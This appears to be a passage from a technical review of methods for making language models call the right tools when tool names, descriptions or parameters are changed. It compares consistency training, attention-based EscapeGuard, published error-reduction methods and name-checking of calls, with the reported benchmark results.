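Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a wider range of changes, including typos, paraphrased descriptions, duplicate tools and misleading names. On unmodified lists, it was about as accurate as a model with ordinary training. Misleading names and notes about cost or speed lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 45.0 points and the new model's by 33.1. The loss from adding wrong tools, most of which had the same name as the right one, did not shrink.

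They also tested how much of the gain depended on training with the same kind of change. When they left misleading names and notes out of the training data, accuracy on those cases rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when they included them. Roughly a third of the improvement therefore came from training on other kinds of change, and the rest required training on misleading names and notes directly.

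### Training for the same choice on equivalent lists

Training on varied tool lists rewards the right call on each list separately, so a model can learn every variation it sees and still depend on a shortcut, such as a tool's position. Tajdini and colleagues add a penalty when a model chooses differently on two equivalent lists.

Their software first replaces all the names with numbered labels. It then makes a second list with new labels, a new order and an inferior copy of each tool, which might be slower, out of date or missing a necessary parameter. The software keeps a record of which tools correspond. On each list, the model's token probabilities give a probability for every tool and for making no call. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

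D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here q(a) is the probability of choice a on the first list, p(a) is its probability on the second, and the sum runs over all the choices. D is zero when the probabilities are the same on both lists. Suppose the model gives the right tool a probability of 0.9 and another tool 0.1 on the first list, but 0.6 and 0.4 on the second. The penalty is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats.

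The method applies this penalty in two ways. One takes a single answer, changes the labels in both the answer and the list, and compares the probabilities at each point where the model chooses a tool. The other has the model write several answers for each list and compares the averages, because the added tools may properly lead to different reasoning. The full training objective is

loss = task loss + λ₁ × (penalty on relabelled answers) + λ₂ × (penalty on separate answers)

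where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. A model could agree with itself by choosing the same wrong tool every time, so the task loss is still needed to reward correct calls. After training, the labels stay in place: software hides the real names from the model and translates its calls back.

Tajdini and colleagues tested the method on 2,501 BFCL requests and thirteen kinds of change absent from training. Some changes added typos or decoy tools, and the rest added a cheaper or faster tool under a new name. The table shows how much the labels, the varied lists and the penalty each contributed. The figures for changed lists are averages over three groups of changes.

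| Training, and names at test time | Qwen2.5-3B, unmodified lists | Qwen2.5-3B, changed lists | Qwen3.5-4B, unmodified lists | Qwen3.5-4B, changed lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original names | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary, numbered labels | 70.7% | 49.5% | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| Varied lists, numbered labels | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Varied lists and penalty, numbered labels | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

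On changed lists, Qwen2.5-3B gained 15.5 points, of which 8.9 came from the labels alone, 4.7 from the varied lists and 1.9 from the penalty. For Qwen3.5-4B, the labels alone lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, the varied lists raised it by 6.3 and the penalty added 1.0. Each configuration had only one training run, so the penalty's gains of one or two points are weak evidence that it helps. On corrupted RoTBench lists, Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.0% without the penalty and 39.7% with it.

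The training did not stop familiar names from misleading the model. When the user asked for the cheaper or faster tool, Qwen2.5-3B with the full method chose and called it correctly 60.5% of the time with numbered labels, but only 28.7% with the original names. Ordinary training gave almost the same results, 59.7% and 29.6%, so the protection in this test came from hiding the names.

The result was more encouraging for AgentLM-7B, a shopping agent. It had almost completely failed when "search" and "click" were renamed "find" and "press", with an average reward of 5.5. After training on varied labels with the first form of the penalty, it earned 76.0 with the same new names, without labels to hide them. Its reward was still zero when the two names were swapped. No comparison model was trained on varied labels without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the labels or the penalty helped.

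Hiding names may also hurt performance in longer tasks. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.0 and 66.7 out of 100 with ordinary training and original names, compared with 68.0 and 57.3 with the full method. The margins of error are wide, especially for the airline, but the ordinary model also scored higher on every group of changed lists. In conversations like these, informative names may help more than protection from misleading ones.

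### Remedies that move errors

A remedy can look successful if researchers test it only on conventional names. Qi and colleagues reproduced five published methods for reducing tool-call errors and trained or calibrated each on the original tool lists. Three involve further training. Relign teaches a model to hold back when unsure, PALADIN uses examples of recovery from faults, and Gorilla trains with retrieved documentation. The other two, LinSteer (the steering method of Wu and colleagues) and PRISMS, alter hidden states. PRISMS intervenes only when a detector finds a likely error.

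The table shows tool-selection error rates for the first two conditions. The average over all six versions also includes input errors in the two versions with new parameter names.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, renamed | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen3.5-9B, original | Qwen3.5-9B, renamed | Qwen3.5-9B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 50.4% | 41.4% | 19.4% | 47.5% | 38.7% |
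| Relign | 14.6% | 55.2% | 42.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% | 39.4% |
| PALADIN | 15.4% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 13.6% | 52.9% | 39.7% |
| Gorilla | 13.2% | 58.9% | 43.4% | 9.1% | 53.7% | 40.4% |
| LinSteer | 15.1% | 54.2% | 42.1% | 12.2% | 55.0% | 39.9% |
| PRISMS | 15.8% | 53.3% | 41.7% | 11.7% | 49.5% | 38.9% |

All five methods reduced errors on the original lists, by 8.0 points on average, but increased errors after renaming. Four methods raised the average error over the six versions by a statistically clear amount, and PRISMS left it about the same. Roughly 80% of the requests that a method corrected on the original list went from right to wrong on at least one other version.

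The methods may still be useful. The average gives each version equal weight, so conventional lists count for only a sixth of it. If at least a third of a developer's requests came with conventional lists, and the rest were spread evenly over the other five versions, every method would reduce errors overall, by the published error rates. The methods would do the most harm to a developer who renames tools often or connects to tools from many sources.

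In Qi and colleagues' paired requests, which share a tool list but need different tools, a method that corrected the first request also introduced an error on the second 37% to 50% of the time. The methods still reduced the total number of errors across these pairs by 9% to 18%.

Qi and colleagues attribute the harm to stronger naming habits. Prior strength rose by 0.04 to 0.14 across the ten combinations of method and model, and the average error increased more where prior strength rose more. The rank correlation between the two increases was 0.96, where 1 means an identical ordering.

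The ten pairs are not independent, because they come from five methods, two models and one set of requests. If they were, a correlation this high would be very unlikely by chance. The correlation might also arise because more forceful methods change everything more, including prior strength. The published figures offer some support for this, since methods that helped more on the original lists tended to do more harm on the other five versions, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The rise in prior strength has a higher correlation with that harm, about 0.9, but ten pairs are too few to tell whether the harm comes from that rise or from the forcefulness of the methods.

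The ten pairs therefore support a prediction about similar methods on similar models, but they don't establish a cause. The earlier experiment that split a steering vector in two is better evidence about the cause, although it covered only one method and one model.

### Directing attention to the tool definitions

Qi and colleagues propose a remedy, EscapeGuard, that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses their conflict probes to estimate from the hidden states how likely the tool list is to conflict with the model's habits. If the estimate is high enough, EscapeGuard makes the model draw more heavily on the tool definitions.

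It does this through attention, the mechanism that combines information from earlier tokens. For each token it is about to write, the model gives every earlier token a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. EscapeGuard raises the scores of tokens in the relevant definitions:

new score = old score + λ × (P − τ) / (1 − τ), if P > τ

P is the probe's conflict estimate, from 0 to 1. The threshold τ is 0.6, and λ, the largest possible increase in the scores, is 1.8. If P is at or below the threshold, the scores stay the same. If P is 0.8, the increase is 0.9. An exponential converts the scores to weights, so each token in the definitions then counts about 2.5 times as much as before, relative to the other tokens. At the largest increase, it counts about six times as much.

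While the model chooses a tool, the increase applies to the names and descriptions of all the tools. Once it has written a tool's name, the increase applies to that tool's parameters. Only a few layers are involved, three for each stage in Llama-3.1-8B.

This table compares Llama-3.1-8B without a remedy, with RoTTuning, and with EscapeGuard. As before, only the two versions with new parameter names include input errors.

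| Version of the tool list | No remedy | RoTTuning | EscapeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Tool renamed | 50.4% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
| Description rewritten | 31.5% | 35.2% | 8.1% |
| Parameters renamed | 46.1% | 36.0% | 29.5% |
| All changed | 59.6% | 50.7% | 25.4% |
| Similar tools added | 38.0% | 43.1% | 24.3% |

Renaming a tool raised the error rate by about 28 percentage points without a remedy and by one point with EscapeGuard. EscapeGuard also worked on newer models, lowering the error rate after renaming from 31.4% to 4.3% in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 27.9% to 3.7% in GLM-5.3-Flash. It barely changed the names that Llama and Qwen produced with no tool list, so it overrides their preference for familiar names instead of removing it.

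It is less certain that the benefit comes from detecting conflicts. EscapeGuard cut errors by two thirds even on the original lists, where conflicts should be less common. In a separate test on Llama and Qwen, the average tool-selection error rate was about 19% with no remedy, 11.2% when the increase in attention applied to every request and 8.3% when it applied only to requests with a detected conflict. Raising attention to randomly chosen prompt tokens also lowered the rate, to 14.8%, perhaps because many of those tokens belonged to the tool list. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making the model use its tool list more, whether or not there is a conflict.

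Parameter values remain a problem. After the parameters were renamed, only 5.2% of Llama's calls to the right tool contained an invented parameter name, but 20.6% had a missing parameter, a wrong type or a wrong value. In the follow-up that changed how programs call each tool, for example by switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, EscapeGuard cut invented parameter names from 11.2% to 5.0% but wrong values only from 12.8% to 12.1%, because paying more attention to a definition does not help a model convert a temperature.

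Similar tools also remain difficult, because the increase applies equally to the right tool and the decoys. When no listed tool was suitable, Llama still made a call 29.6% of the time, down from 41.3%.

The method makes generation 4% to 6% slower. Each new version of a model needs new probes, which take 15 to 25 minutes to train on one graphics processor. The larger restriction is that the software has to read hidden states and change attention scores. A company could do this with its own models, but customers using an ordinary interface could not.

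The same team designed the six versions, the probes and the remedy. The probes were tested on new requests, but they were trained on tools that the researchers had renamed in much the same way, whereas the five earlier methods were trained only on conventional names. This gives EscapeGuard an advantage it might not have with names from real products. RoTTuning was also trained on altered names and performed much worse, so the advantage probably doesn't explain the whole result. An independent test with names that developers have actually changed would be more convincing.

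### Checking a call before it runs

The simplest outside check compares the name in a call with the names on the list. If the model writes send_email, the program can refuse the call and return an error that lists msg_dispatch and search_recipes as the valid names. Unlike a grammar that forbids send_email, the error gives the model information missing from the original prompt, namely that send_email is unavailable.

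Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, describes a check of this kind in an assistant for financial advisers, built on Qwen3-14B with about twenty tools. It has three layers:

- The prompt lists all valid tool names and their schemas at every step.
- The software checks each name before running a call, and returns the valid names if it finds no match.
- About 5% of the first-stage training examples show a model writing an invalid name, reading the error and then choosing a valid tool.

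Calls to invented tools fell from about 8% after the first stage of training, which already included the recovery examples, to under 1% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning gave an answer no credit for correctness if it contained an invented name, however good its inputs were. Liu did not test the layers separately, so the training could account for most of the fall. The tools also kept their names, so the model could have learned them.

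Returning an error works only if the model tries again. Zhou and colleagues tested this by answering a model's first call with an error, such as a timeout or a notice that a parameter was no longer valid. A 3-billion-parameter model failed 808 of these cases, and in 47% of the failures it made no second call, often telling the user that the tool had failed. After the model was trained on altered tool lists, failures fell to 702, and it made no second call in 34% of them. An error that names the valid tools should be easier to recover from than a timeout, and larger models may need less help.

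Another option is to replace an invalid name with the closest valid one, which avoids a second request to the model. Lee and colleagues tried this as an alternative to PA-Tool and found gains of less than 3%. Similar spelling is a poor guide when a tool has an entirely new name. It takes nine single-character changes to turn send_email into msg_dispatch and ten to turn it into search_recipes, so this method would choose the right tool by a margin of only one change.

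In the Amharic example, Qi and colleagues renamed translateAmharic to lang_convert_amh. If a model wrote the old name, the closest match would be another translation tool, such as translateHausa, and the program would run the wrong tool without reporting an error. Matching is safer for small slips, such as sendEmail for send_email, and when the program accepts only very close matches.

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it has the least evidence behind it. A developer could tell the model to copy names exactly from the list of valid names and to expect unfamiliar ones. Liu believes that listing the valid names at each step reduces invented ones, but gives no result for the list alone. Most tool-calling interfaces already provide such a list. In the closest test, which was on code, Shen and colleagues tried a warning and placeholders, which only partly reduced the harm from misleading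 names.

### Choosing among the methods

The methods differ most in the access they require:

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name randomisation | Model weights | A training run and clear descriptions | Tools with vague descriptions |
| RoTTuning and similar training | Model weights | A training run with altered lists | Changes unlike those in training |
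| Consistency training | Model weights, and software to hide names | Extra sampled answers during training | Wrong inputs, and possibly more errors in long tasks |
| EscapeGuard | Hidden states and attention scores | 4–6% slower, with new probes for each model | Wrong values and confusion between similar tools |
| Name check with an error message | The program that runs the calls | Another request to the model after each error | Wrong tools that are on the list |
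| Closest valid name | The program that runs the calls | Almost none | Wrong tools, including some that the match selects |
| Prompt wording | The prompt | A few extra tokens | Not measured |

A developer who uses a closed model is limited to the last three methods, renaming the tools, and whatever strict mode the provider offers. A name check is the safest of the three because it stops an invented call before it runs and adds little overhead when the model makes no mistake. It can be combined with any of the other methods.

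A name check can't detect a call to the wrong listed tool, so its value after a renaming depends on how many of the new errors are invented names. Qi and colleagues do not report that figure. If nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors on renamed tools were calls to the old names, an error message might correct most of them, but any calls to similar listed tools would still run.
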